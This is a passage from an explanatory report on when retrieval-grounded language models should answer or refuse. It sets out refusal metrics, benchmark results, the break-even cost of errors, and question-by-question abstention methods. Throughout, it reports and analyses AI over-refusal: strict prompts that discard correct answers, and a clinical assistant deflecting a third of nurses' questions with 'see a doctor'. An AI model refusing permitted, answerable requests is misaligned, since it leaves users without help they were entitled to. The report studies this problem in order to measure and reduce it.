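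The area under the curve combines two effects, rising both when the confidence scores improve and when the model gets more answers right. It also gives equal weight to levels of coverage that nobody would use, such as answering one question in five. A developer who needs to answer at least 80% of customers would do better to look at the curve from 80% coverage upwards.

The curve also allows a fairer test of a strict prompt. In the invented example, the developer could keep the permissive prompt and discard its least confident answers until coverage falls to 61.0%, the level of the strict prompt. If selective accuracy is then above 85.1%, discarding by confidence is a better way of choosing what to refuse than the strict prompt, and if it is below, the strict prompt is better. Discarding answers at random would leave selective accuracy at about 71.8%.

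### Asking the refused questions again

A developer can also ask the model the refused questions again, without letting it refuse, to see how many it answers correctly. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) base a measure called the Refusal Index on this method.

Suppose that in the invented example the model refuses 390 questions under the strict prompt and, when forced to answer them, gets 160 right and 230 wrong. Then 59% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, which is a direct test of the second premise. Without any refusals, the model would have got 679 questions right. Refusing 390 at random would have kept about 414 correct answers, and refusing all the questions it would get wrong before any it would get right would have kept 610. The strict prompt kept 519, roughly halfway between.

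The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that its answer would be wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

Nobody can observe these probabilities from a single response, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from four counts: refused and wrong when forced (230 in the example), refused and right when forced (160), answered wrongly (91) and answered correctly (519). They assume that each question has a hidden score for refusal and a hidden score for error, which together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score passes a threshold, and errs when the error score passes another. The overall refusal and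 error rates fix the two thresholds. The researchers choose the ρ that makes the four counts most likely, and convert it:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

In the example, ρ is about 0.68 and the index about 0.66.

To check the estimate, they also directly measured each model's tendency to refuse by asking each question 100 times. Across models, the Refusal Index had a correlation of 85% with a standard measure of how well that tendency separated right answers from wrong ones. The index needs far fewer responses than the direct measurement.

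Pan and colleagues tried four prompts with different levels of caution on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without documents. They measured variation across the prompts as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Averaged over five models, this was 39% for the refusal rate, 31% for the share of correct answers, 19% for selective accuracy and 9% for the Refusal Index. The index varied more for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. More cautious prompts made the models refuse more often but mostly didn't make them better at choosing what to refuse. This agrees with the Meta experiment on emphasizing "I don't know".

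Refusals seem to become less selective when models are given documents that lack a usable answer. Across five models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts without any passages, 0.32 when the test included passages with the answer removed, and 0.24 when it included passages that contradicted each other. The last two averages describe a mixture, because those passages came without reference answers and Pan and colleagues combined them half and half with the ordinary Wikipedia questions.

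When the method is applied to a strict grounding instruction, the second prompt should both require an answer and allow outside knowledge. If it requires an answer but still forbids outside knowledge, the model has to break one of the rules whenever the passages lack the answer. The developer should also keep the two groups of questions apart, because someone who accepts the third premise would not count an answer from memory as a loss. The method also needs a model that answers when told to. Pan and colleagues count a refusal on the second attempt as a wrong answer.

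### What counts as a refusal

All these figures depend on sorting responses into correct, wrong and refused, and models decline in many ways. Pan and colleagues first searched for a fixed word that the prompt told models to use when declining. They then had GPT-4o mini compare each remaining response with the reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Under their instructions, the judge classifies a response as not attempted if it lacks the essential information but doesn't contradict the reference. "The road runs through Victoria" therefore counts as a refusal when the question asks for the capital, although it contains no admission of ignorance. Any response that includes "UNKNOWN" also counts as a refusal, whatever else it contains. Trust-Score, by contrast, gives partial credit to a response that includes some of the facts.

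A reply such as "The documents do not give the date", followed by the correct date from general knowledge, is even harder to classify. The judge used by Pan and colleagues would presumably grade it as correct, since its instructions allow hedging. A program that searches for phrases like "do not give" would classify it as a refusal, and under the context standard it is a missed refusal. Permissive prompts probably produce more of these replies than strict ones do, so the rule for classifying them can determine which type of prompt scores better. It is safer to count these replies and other partial answers separately.

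Errors in passage labels can also distort the measurement of refusals. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has. The reference answer is 38, and one passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail. A program that looks for the reference answer in the text would label the question as answerable, and a model that rightly refused would appear to have refused wrongly. They therefore had a second model confirm that the passage supports the answer.

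### Refusing for the wrong reason

A model can be right to refuse a question but give the wrong explanation. RefusalBench scores both the decision and the explanation, as does the newer *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), which contains 889 multi-step questions, each with a flaw in one step. One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. That scientist is Isaac Newton, so no such hit exists. GPT-5.4 found enough evidence to establish this in its first search, but it continued and answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John.

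Of the flawed questions, 486 contain a false premise, 317 ask for a fact that nobody knows and 86 are missing a detail. Ten models could search Wikipedia up to eight times per question, and their instructions did not mention refusing. A refusal counted as fully correct only if it identified the flaw. A model could also identify the flaw by asking for clarification or qualifying its response.

| Model | Refused, right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches |
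|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best model refused for the right reason less than half the time. The models mostly failed by not refusing at all. When they did refuse, they usually identified the flaw, in 84.7% to 98.4% of refusals depending on the model (the highest was GLM-5.1, with 123 of 125). RefusalBench found many more refusals for the wrong reason, perhaps because its models had to choose among fixed codes that overlap, while here a judge read an explanation in the model's own words.

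Models refused 17.1% to 59.0% of the questions with a false premise, but only 1.2% to 11.6% of those with a missing detail, which they tended to fill in themselves. Every model also did better when the flaw came in the last step, perhaps because a flaw near the beginning is easy to miss when the rest of the question makes sense.

Search made nine of the ten models worse. Depending on the model, it overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct refusals given without search and turned only 4.2% to 16.9% of the other responses into correct refusals. The comparison shows the effect of access to search, not of a grounding instruction.

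The last column of the table shows a fourth outcome, beyond the usual three, in which a model uses all its searches and returns nothing. This is neither an answer nor a refusal. If these blanks counted as refusals, Qwen3.6 27B would have refused 74% of the questions instead of 19%, and would look like one of the most cautious models even though it had failed to finish.

GLM-5.1 also served as the judge. Its labels matched a human reviewer's in 75 of 86 cases, so its true agreement could be anywhere from about 79% to 93%. It was good at recognizing answers and correct refusals, but it identified only 55% of refusals in which the model had failed at an earlier, valid step. A judge this accurate can detect a large difference between two prompts, such as the 15-point rise in over-refusal in the invented example, but a difference of two or three points could come from the judge's errors.

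Every question in HopRefusalBench has a flaw, so a system that treated all questions as flawed could score very well. The results therefore show missed refusals but cannot show over-refusal.

### What a comparison of two prompts should report

Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects. Commey reports that when Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from supplied passages, adding a set of generic rules to the prompt cut the number of responses that passed every check from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. The checks tested only for citation markers and expected words, so the drop doesn't show that the answers became less faithful. Commey recommends testing both answerable and unanswerable questions, reporting confidence intervals, and recording each version of the prompt and the model.

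For two grounding prompts, the minimum is:

1. The number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals under each prompt, given separately for questions with sufficient and insufficient context. These twelve numbers are enough to calculate every rate in the second table of this section.
2. The number of correct and wrong answers that became refusals, and of refusals that became answers, since net totals can hide both.
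3. Average faithfulness over the answered questions only, with the number of answers it covers and the tool's definition of a faithful claim.
4. The rules for classifying refusals, partial answers and blanks, and how often the judge agreed with a person on a sample from each prompt.
5. The exact wording of both prompts, the version of the model, and the standard for deciding which questions it should have answered.
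6. A confidence interval for each rate. If a model misses 5 refusals out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. With 50 out of 300, the range narrows to about 13% to 21%.

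## The price of a wrong answer and the price of a refusal

The fourth premise in the case for strict instructions is that a wrong answer is so much worse than a refusal that avoiding wrong answers makes up for the correct answers lost. How much worse it is depends on who is asking and why, so experiments cannot measure it. But they can show how much worse a wrong answer must be for a strict instruction to be worth using.

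### When a system should answer

One scoring rule gives a correct answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. A wrong answer therefore cancels L correct ones.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

A refusal scores 0, so the system should answer if this is above zero, which means p > L(1 − p). Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

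p > L / (1 + L)

| Price of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The threshold rises quickly and then flattens as L increases. Raising L from 0 to 1 adds 50 points to the threshold, but raising L from 3 to 9 adds only 15, so a developer who is sure that errors are serious doesn't need a very exact value for L.

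The rule is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some too worn or noisy to identify with confidence. Chow assigned a weight to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, Chow fixed the rejection rate and minimized errors, which in this report's terms means fixing coverage and maximizing selective accuracy.

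Later work on classifiers that can decline to classify uses a different scale. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule with a penalty of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The classifier should reject if the probability of its best guess is at most 1 − c. This is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + L), so an L of 3 corresponds to a c of 0.25.

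*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the optimal rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. The lack of exact probabilities is a serious problem for language models. When the small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* answered from memory, their average reported confidence was 91 out of 100, but they got only 12% of the tested questions right (some of the rest were refusals). Even with an L of 9, a system that relied on those reports would give many wrong answers.

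A strict grounding instruction doesn't use p. If no passage names the capital of Victoria, the model has to refuse however sure it is. If its answer, "Melbourne", is 99% likely to be right, refusing gives a better expected score only when L is above 99. Few travel companies would set L that high, so anyone who still wants the refusal has to rely on the third premise, that the model shouldn't answer without support.

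### Telling the model the price

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the price in the question itself. The suggested wording tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold rule solved for L. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

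The proposal responds to the lack of any penalty for wrong answers in most benchmarks. Of ten popular evaluations the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give some. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

According to the paper, the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the real harm it does, but this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The paper therefore accepts somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. A company with one chatbot and one group of customers has an easier task, since it only has to set a penalty for its own use.

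### The break-even price between two prompts

The same scores can compare two prompts. A prompt that produces C correct and W wrong answers scores C − L × W. If the strict prompt reduces both numbers, it scores higher when

L > correct answers lost / wrong answers avoided

For the first section's two hypothetical cases, the break-even prices are 0.67 (10/15) and 4 (20/5). The experiments on refusal wording give these:

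| Change to the prompt | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on "I don't know" (Kachuee and colleagues) | 6.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.9 |
| Refusal rule, supportive passages, exact-match grading (Setiawan) | 173 | 205 | 0.84 |
| The same, if every near-miss counts as correct | 307 | 71 | 4.3 |

This calculation is closely related to the threshold rule. On net, 65% of the answers lost in the Meta experiment were correct, which is also the threshold for an L of 1.9. A strict prompt is worth using if the answers it suppresses are, on average, less likely to be correct than the threshold.

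These prices are approximate. Kachuee and colleagues tested two other prompts without the emphasis, and comparing against those gives break-even prices of 1.5 and 2.3. In Setiawan's experiment, sampling error alone means the break-even price could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.0, and the choice of grading method changes it far more.

The break-even price was 0.84 in Setiawan's experiment, which added a refusal rule, and 1.9 in the Meta experiment, which emphasized an existing one. The lower price seems to come from weaker answers in Setiawan's experiment, not from better choices about what to refuse. Only 57% of the answers there were correct, compared with 79% in the Meta experiment, so refusing at random would have had a break-even price of about 1.3 in Setiawan's experiment and 3.7 in Meta's. Compared with random refusal, adding the rule cut the price by about a third, and emphasizing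 it cut the price by about half. The experiments also used different models, questions and graders, so the two prices don't show that adding a refusal rule works better than emphasizing an existing one.

Setiawan's figure also covers only questions for which the model had good passages. With a false passage in the context, 4.3% of the answers were correct across all the methods tested. If a refusal rule removes a typical sample of these answers, its break-even price is about 0.05. A system whose search often fails or returns false documents would have a lower overall break-even price than the table suggests.

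Most of these thresholds are modest. Someone who thinks that a wrong answer does more harm than two correct answers do good can defend the emphasis on "I don't know", even though most of the answers it removed were correct. The fourth premise can therefore make up for a failure of the second. But if Setiawan's near-misses were really correct answers, this defence would require an error to outweigh more than four correct answers.

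### Scoring rules as prices

Every score that combines correct answers, errors and refusals sets a price, even if its designers didn't think of it that way.

| Scoring rule | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Equivalent L | Answer if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| LiveRAG 2025, as announced | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Correct answers minus wrong answers | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
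| Stated confidence target of 75% | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 75% |

Kachuee and colleagues use correct answers minus wrong answers as their main score. They say this penalizes a wrong answer twice as much as a missing one, which is true relative to a correct answer, since a refusal scores one point lower and an error two points lower. By this measure, the emphasis on "I don't know" was a mistake, because it lowered the score from 50.5 to 47.7.

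Two models can also get the same score with different numbers of wrong answers. On 100 questions from ExpertQA, a set written by specialists in various fields, the original model in that study got 86 right and 3 wrong, and the version that Kachuee and colleagues trained got 84 right and 1 wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives both a score of 83. A hospital would probably prefer the trained version and a travel company the original, although a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

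LiveRAG was a 2025 competition in which teams had two hours to answer 500 questions using the same small language model and collection of web pages. *Challenge Details*, published by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, announced a scale of 2 points for a correct answer with no irrelevant content, 1 for a useful answer with some irrelevant content, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a response that doesn't answer the question. A wrong answer presumably also scores −1. If so, a team that expected 2 points for every correct answer should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above one in three.

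That is a small penalty for errors, but it suited the competition. The collection contained an answer to every question, so refusing could help only when the search had failed.

The announcement also included a separate scale for faithfulness, which gave an answer 1 if the retrieved passages supported every part of it, 0 if they supported some of it and −1 if they supported none. The organizers promised that both scores would count. Suppose they had added the two, with a refusal still scoring 0. A correct answer from memory would earn 2 − 1 = 1 point and a wrong one −1 − 1 = −2, so the chance of being correct above which an unsupported answer scores better on average than a refusal would rise from one third to two thirds. A formula like this turns the third premise into a penalty that discourages unsupported answers without banning them.

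The organizers, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), repeat in *SIGIR 2025* that correctness and faithfulness both contributed to the final evaluation, but they give no formula for combining the two scores, and faithfulness had no visible effect on who won. Their leaderboards rank the teams by correctness alone. In one session, a team with a faithfulness score of −0.91 finished just ahead of a team with 0.46. In the other, the team with the second-highest faithfulness came last. The organizers then used the correctness scores to choose 13 teams for manual review, and the reviewers graded how much of the reference answer each response covered, how relevant it was and how well it read.

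The correctness score also changed from the announced version. A judge model split each reference answer into claims and gave 1 for a claim that the response supported, 0 for one it left out and −1 for one it contradicted, so L is 1 for each claim. Carmel and colleagues then combined the result with a measure of relevance and rescaled it to run from −1 to 2. They don't explain the rescaling, so the final penalty for a wrong answer is unclear.

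### An assistant for nurse-midwives

These scores all treat a refusal as neutral, which is hard to accept in a clinic. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where specialist help is limited and internet connections are unreliable. The assistant runs offline on an Android device. For each question, it retrieves three passages from 87 guideline documents, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, writes an answer with citations.

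With the original prompt, the model deflected about a third of the questions, for example by answering "see a doctor" without saying what to do first. Ren redesigned the prompt and tested both versions on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, with two other models for comparison. A judge model checked how many of the expert answer's key facts each response included, and graded the response's safety. A "potentially harmful" response carries a small risk that could often be caught, and a "dangerous" one gives advice that would harm a patient who followed it.

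| Model and prompt | Deflected | Key facts conveyed | Potentially harmful | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 32.7% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 0 of 312 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, redesigned | 3.2% | 27.9% | 15.7% | 1 of 312 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, original | 1.9% | 29.7% | 24.4% | 4 of 312 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, redesigned | 0.6% | 35.1% | 31.4% | 11 of 312 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, original | 0.3% | 29.5% | 8.3% | 1 of 312 |
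| Qwen3.5 397B, redesigned | 0.0% | 42.0% | 12.5% | 0 of 312 |

With the redesigned prompt, Gemma 4 gave about 92 fewer deflections and twice as much correct guidance, but also about nine more potentially harmful answers. The increase in harmful answers is small enough that it could be due to chance. A second model reviewed the one answer flagged as dangerous and classified it as standard first aid for choking.

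Counting a complete set of key facts as one correct answer and each potentially harmful or dangerous answer as one error gives a rough break-even value of L. The original prompt is better only if L is above about 4.4 for Gemma 4, or about 0.6 for Gemma 3n, which rarely deflected in the first place. The change of wording was therefore probably worthwhile for Gemma 4 but probably harmful for Gemma 3n, a model of the same size.

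A single L also counts all errors as equally bad. One of Gemma 3n's dangerous answers gave a penicillin dose for syphilis that was about ten times too low, which is much worse than a vague recommendation. Ren chose Gemma 4 for the assistant because it was safer and about twice as faithful to its sources, although Gemma 3n conveyed more of the key facts.

Ren measured faithfulness separately on 2,989 questions, using passages already known to be relevant. Under the redesigned prompt, the number of Gemma 4 answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55, while the number that contradicted the passages fell from 51 to 44. Together, the two kinds rose from 2.6% to 3.3% of all answers. The counts are probably too low, because the second judge reviewed only answers that the first had flagged. An unsupported addition may also be medically correct, since three passages can't contain everything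 a clinician knows.

The redesigned prompt changed several things at once. It identifies the user as a clinician, not the patient, treats every clinical question as in scope, requires first steps before any referral, and allows standard drugs and doses with a reminder to check the local protocol. It also contains a permissive grounding instruction, under which the model should say if the passages aren't relevant and then answer from established medical knowledge. Ren didn't test these changes separately, so the improvement can't be credited to the grounding instruction. "See a doctor" also differs from "the documents do not contain the answer" and may have resulted from medical caution.

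No clinician has reviewed the answers, and a planned field test with nurse-midwives didn't take place. The benchmark therefore can't show what a nurse would have done after being told to see a doctor.

### What the user does after a refusal

Scoring a refusal as 0 assumes that the user gives up and is no better or worse off. Usually the user tries something else. Let q be the chance that this other source gives the right answer, and let k be the cost of using it, again measured in correct answers. If an error from the other source does the same damage as an error from the chatbot, a refusal is worth

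q − (1 − q) × L − k

The chatbot should answer if p − (1 − p) × L is larger than this, which simplifies to

p > q − k / (1 + L)

If the user can consult another source without expense or effort, L does not affect the decision, and the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than that source. However harmful errors are, refusing does no good if it sends people to a worse source.

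The following figures are invented, but they show how far the two rules can diverge:

| User and next step after a refusal | L | q | k | Threshold if a refusal scores 0 | Threshold with the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler, searches the web | 1 | 95% | 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| Lawyer, searches a case database | 9 | 98% | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| News reader, asks a less careful chatbot | 3 | 70% | 0.2 | 75% | 65% |
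| Nurse in an emergency, looks for a senior colleague | 9 | 95% | 3 | 90% | 65% |

The traveler's threshold rises because a reliable answer is seconds away and a doubtful one adds little. The nurse's threshold falls because of the delay, even though an error is as serious for the nurse as for the lawyer. If no colleague is available, q falls and the nurse's threshold drops further.

L also depends on how carefully users check the answers they receive. A lawyer who looks up every cited case before relying on it will catch an invented one, so the error only wastes some time. If the same citation reaches a court, the harm is much greater. A mistake does almost no harm to a traveler who checks the answer on a map, which is a reason to let the chatbot answer more freely than the table suggests. A developer who assumes that everyone checks carefully will set L too low.

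The company and its customers may also disagree about how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. An insurer may be held responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer about a policy, but probably not for what the customer reads on a forum after the chatbot refuses to answer. If the insurer counts only the chatbot's errors, it will overestimate how much a strict instruction helps customers, and the chatbot will refuse more often than is good for them.

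Developers can make refusals less harmful as well as less frequent. A customer who is told only "I don't have that information" has to start again. A refusal that links to the closest policy document, or gives the telephone number of someone who knows, raises q and lowers k. Ren's redesigned prompt similarly asks for the first steps the nurse can take now as well as the advice to refer the patient.

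## Deciding question by question whether to answer

The threshold rule needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and a grounding instruction doesn't supply one. Under such an instruction, the model writes the answer and decides whether to give it in a single step, so the developer can adjust that decision only by changing the wording. Several research groups have instead left the model unchanged and added a separate component that decides whether to answer, which lets a developer change the threshold without changing the prompt.

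### Combining confidence with sufficiency

Joren and colleagues' version, selective generation, uses two signals, one of which is a label marking the context as sufficient or insufficient. Refusing based on the label alone would discard every answer from an insufficient context, including nearly half of GPT-4o's correct answers on MuSiQue.

The other signal is the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was correct. That is expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the higher probability.

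A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, turns the two signals into one estimate. With invented weights, it might look like this, where sufficiency is 1 or 0:

z = −3 + 4 × confidence + 1.5 × sufficiency

chance of being correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Confidence | Context | Estimated chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Sufficient | 89% |
| 0.9 | Insufficient | 65% |
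| 0.5 | Sufficient | 62% |
| 0.5 | Insufficient | 27% |

With a threshold of 50%, the system refuses only the last answer, and with 75% it gives only the first. Refusing based on the label would discard the second answer and keep the third, which is slightly less likely to be right. Real estimates are rarely accurate enough to rely on directly, so it is safer to choose the threshold by checking coverage and selective accuracy on a separate set of questions.

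The combination increased the share of answered questions that were correct by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B, but only when the system answered just the questions it was most confident about.

The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suspect that confidence alone already identified most of the predictable errors. The label may also have been less accurate on MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. To save computation, they took the label from a smaller rater that processed the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled the context sufficient if any one chunk was. A question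 that needs two facts from different chunks would therefore get the wrong label.

### Checking the answer instead of the passages

A sufficiency label doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it can't catch a model that misreads a good passage. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines a task that addresses this, called Answering with Faithfulness. The system receives a question and passages, returns an answer, and predicts whether the passages support it. If the prediction is negative, the system does something else, such as refusing or passing the question to a larger model.

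They score a system with two measures:

precision = answers correctly marked as faithful / all answers marked as faithful

recall = answers correctly marked as faithful / questions with sufficient context

Suppose 80 questions have sufficient context, the model gives faithful answers to 60 of them, and the check accepts 54 of those. Recall is 54/80, or 67.5%. Both the 20 questions the model did not answer faithfully and the 6 faithful answers the check rejected lower recall. In the experiments, an answer counted as faithful only if it also matched the reference answer, so these scores measure whether answers are both supported and correct.

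Filice and colleagues compared several ways of making the prediction:

- *Refusal prompt*: the model replies "DONT KNOW" if the answer isn't in the passages.
- *Check before answering*: the model judges whether the passages contain an answer, which is a sufficiency check.
- *Check after answering*: a small entailment model tests whether any passage supports the statement that this is the answer to the question. The two largest models did this check themselves.

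The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over Natural Questions, NoMIRACL and the biomedical set BioASQ. In every column the model reasons about the passages before it answers.

| Model | Refusal prompt | No check | Check before | Check after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 63.8 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 70B | 69.4 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
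| Qwen 72B | 72.3 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Checking the finished answer worked best for all six models in the study. Its lead over a refusal prompt is small for the large models and may be partly an artifact, because Filice and colleagues report the score for each of the two checks at the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves. A refusal prompt can't benefit in this way because it has no threshold. This is also a practical drawback, since a hospital that wants fewer errors has no threshold to adjust.

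Without the reasoning step, all four small models (3 to 10 billion parameters) scored lower with a refusal prompt than when the system accepted every answer.

Filice and colleagues also put their check into the method from Joren and colleagues, in place of the sufficiency label. These are the areas under the coverage-accuracy curve for the Llama models:

| Model and questions | Confidence alone | With sufficiency | With check after answering |
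|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 68.3 | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 67.3 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| 70B, Natural Questions | 74.8 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| 3B, BioASQ | 25.5 | 22.7 | 31.3 |
| 8B, BioASQ | 58.8 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| 70B, BioASQ | 71.5 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

The new check gave the best result in all ten combinations of model and question set they tested. They describe sufficiency as consistently matching or beating confidence alone, but in their figures it is slightly lower in six of the ten, all involving Llama 3B or the Falcon models (3B and 10B). This may be because small models are poor judges of sufficiency. Each model apparently judged it for itself here, whereas Joren and colleagues used a separate rater with 24 billion parameters.

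*SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a similar check that classifies the passages as supporting the answer, refuting it, or being insufficient. The system answers only if the passages are classified as supporting the answer and the probability of support, minus a penalty for uncertainty and for disagreement among the passages, passes a threshold.

### Choosing between the passages and the model's memory

All these faithfulness checks would reject the answer "Melbourne" if no passage named the capital of Victoria. An insurer would want that, but a travel company might prefer a system that also estimates whether the model's own answer is good enough to use.

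Zhou and colleagues, who studied how irrelevant passages affect a model's knowledge, proposed a two-stage rule. The model first answers the question several times without the passages and several times with them. If the answers mostly agree, uncertainty is low.

In the first stage, the system checks how uncertain the model is without passages and how much the passages change that uncertainty. If the model gives the same closing date for the Winter Olympics nearly every time without passages, the system can rely on the model's memory. If the model names a different Citrus Bowl winner each time without passages but the same one every time with them, the passages probably contain the answer. If neither source looks reliable, the system moves to a second stage, where it refuses if uncertainty is above another threshold. Zhou and colleagues set all the thresholds on separate development questions.

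They tested the rule in the hardest case for over-refusal, with ten irrelevant passages and no good one. Overall accuracy here counts correct answers plus refusals of questions the model didn't know:

| Method, Qwen-2.5-7B without extra training | Over-refusal | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added decision | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Single uncertainty threshold | 77.0% | 43.7% |
| Two-stage rule | 28.2% | 52.3% |

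Over-refusal is 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a system that refuses whenever uncertainty is high. Compared with the model without an added decision about whether to answer, over-refusal falls by only about seven points, though overall accuracy rises by much more.

Even 52.3% is only about three points better than refusing every question, which would have scored about 49% because the model should have refused about half of them. The published figures may also contain an error. The two-stage system reportedly refused 28.2% of the questions it should have answered and got 10.4% of them wrong, which leaves about 61% right. That would give its answers an F1 score of at least 0.47, but the published score is 0.24.

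The rule also takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a time, so using it on one question would take 32 responses. This test included no good passages, so it doesn't measure how often the rule would wrongly select the model's memory over a passage with the right answer.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, separately estimate the chance that a model's answer from memory is right and the chance that its answer from the context is right. For each of four small models, they collected about 69,000 pairs of questions and contexts and recorded whether each answer was right. They then trained two small predictors, one for each source, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The system gives the answer with the higher estimate, and refuses if both estimates are below 0.5.

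They compared it with prompts that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The score gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong, among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary retrieval prompt | 72.9% | 36.4% | 19.8 |
| | Best prompt | 59.8% | 28.8% | 25.4 |
| | Two predictors | 65.0% | 16.2% | 43.9 |
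| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary retrieval prompt | 87.1% | 43.6% | 11.1 |
| | Best prompt | 81.6% | 38.5% | 18.8 |
| | Two predictors | 58.5% | 12.9% | 43.4 |

With Llama, the predictors let the system answer more questions than the best prompt did, with far fewer errors. With Qwen, some of the improvement comes from refusing more questions. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match the best prompt's coverage, the error rate among answered questions was still 19 to 53% lower, depending on the model.

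These results probably overstate how well the method would work in an ordinary service. The question sets focus on conflicts between the context and the model's memory, which are likely to be rarer there, and the predictors were trained on the same sets. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer every question, the predictors raised its accuracy on ConflictBank, a set built around such conflicts, to 80.2%, compared with 69.6% for the best method that needed no fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, the predictors reached 52.1%, compared with 51.7%. The method also needs six reasoned answers per question, three from each source.

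### Reading the decision from the model's activations

Huq and colleagues, who found that some models given refusal prompts always answered and others refused too much, also used activations. Their router, a logistic regression, runs before the model writes anything. It takes the activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the documents contain one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. The system can then answer, refuse or report the conflict.

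They trained it on 70% of their questions and tested it on 20%, using the rest to choose the layer. Across the 16 models, it chose the right response 69 to 91% of the time. For the three models that did best with prompts, the results were:

| Model | Best of four prompts | Router | Router, one answer | Router, no answer | Router, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 90% | 86% | 93% | 90% |
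| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 89% | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% | 69% | 93% | 84% |

OLMo improved the most. With prompts, it had responded correctly to an average of only 41% of the questions that the documents answered, and the router raised this to 86%. So OLMo's activations distinguished good documents from useless ones quite well, even though its written responses often didn't. For gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test, the best prompt did as well as the router.

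The comparison favors the router, which learned from thousands of labeled examples of the same kind as the test, while the prompts had none. But a classifier that Huq and colleagues trained on the text alone was right only 36% of the time, close to guessing, so the router wasn't just picking up on the wording.

The router also produces a confidence score. When Huq and colleagues kept only the half of its decisions with the highest scores, average accuracy across 12 models rose to 94%.

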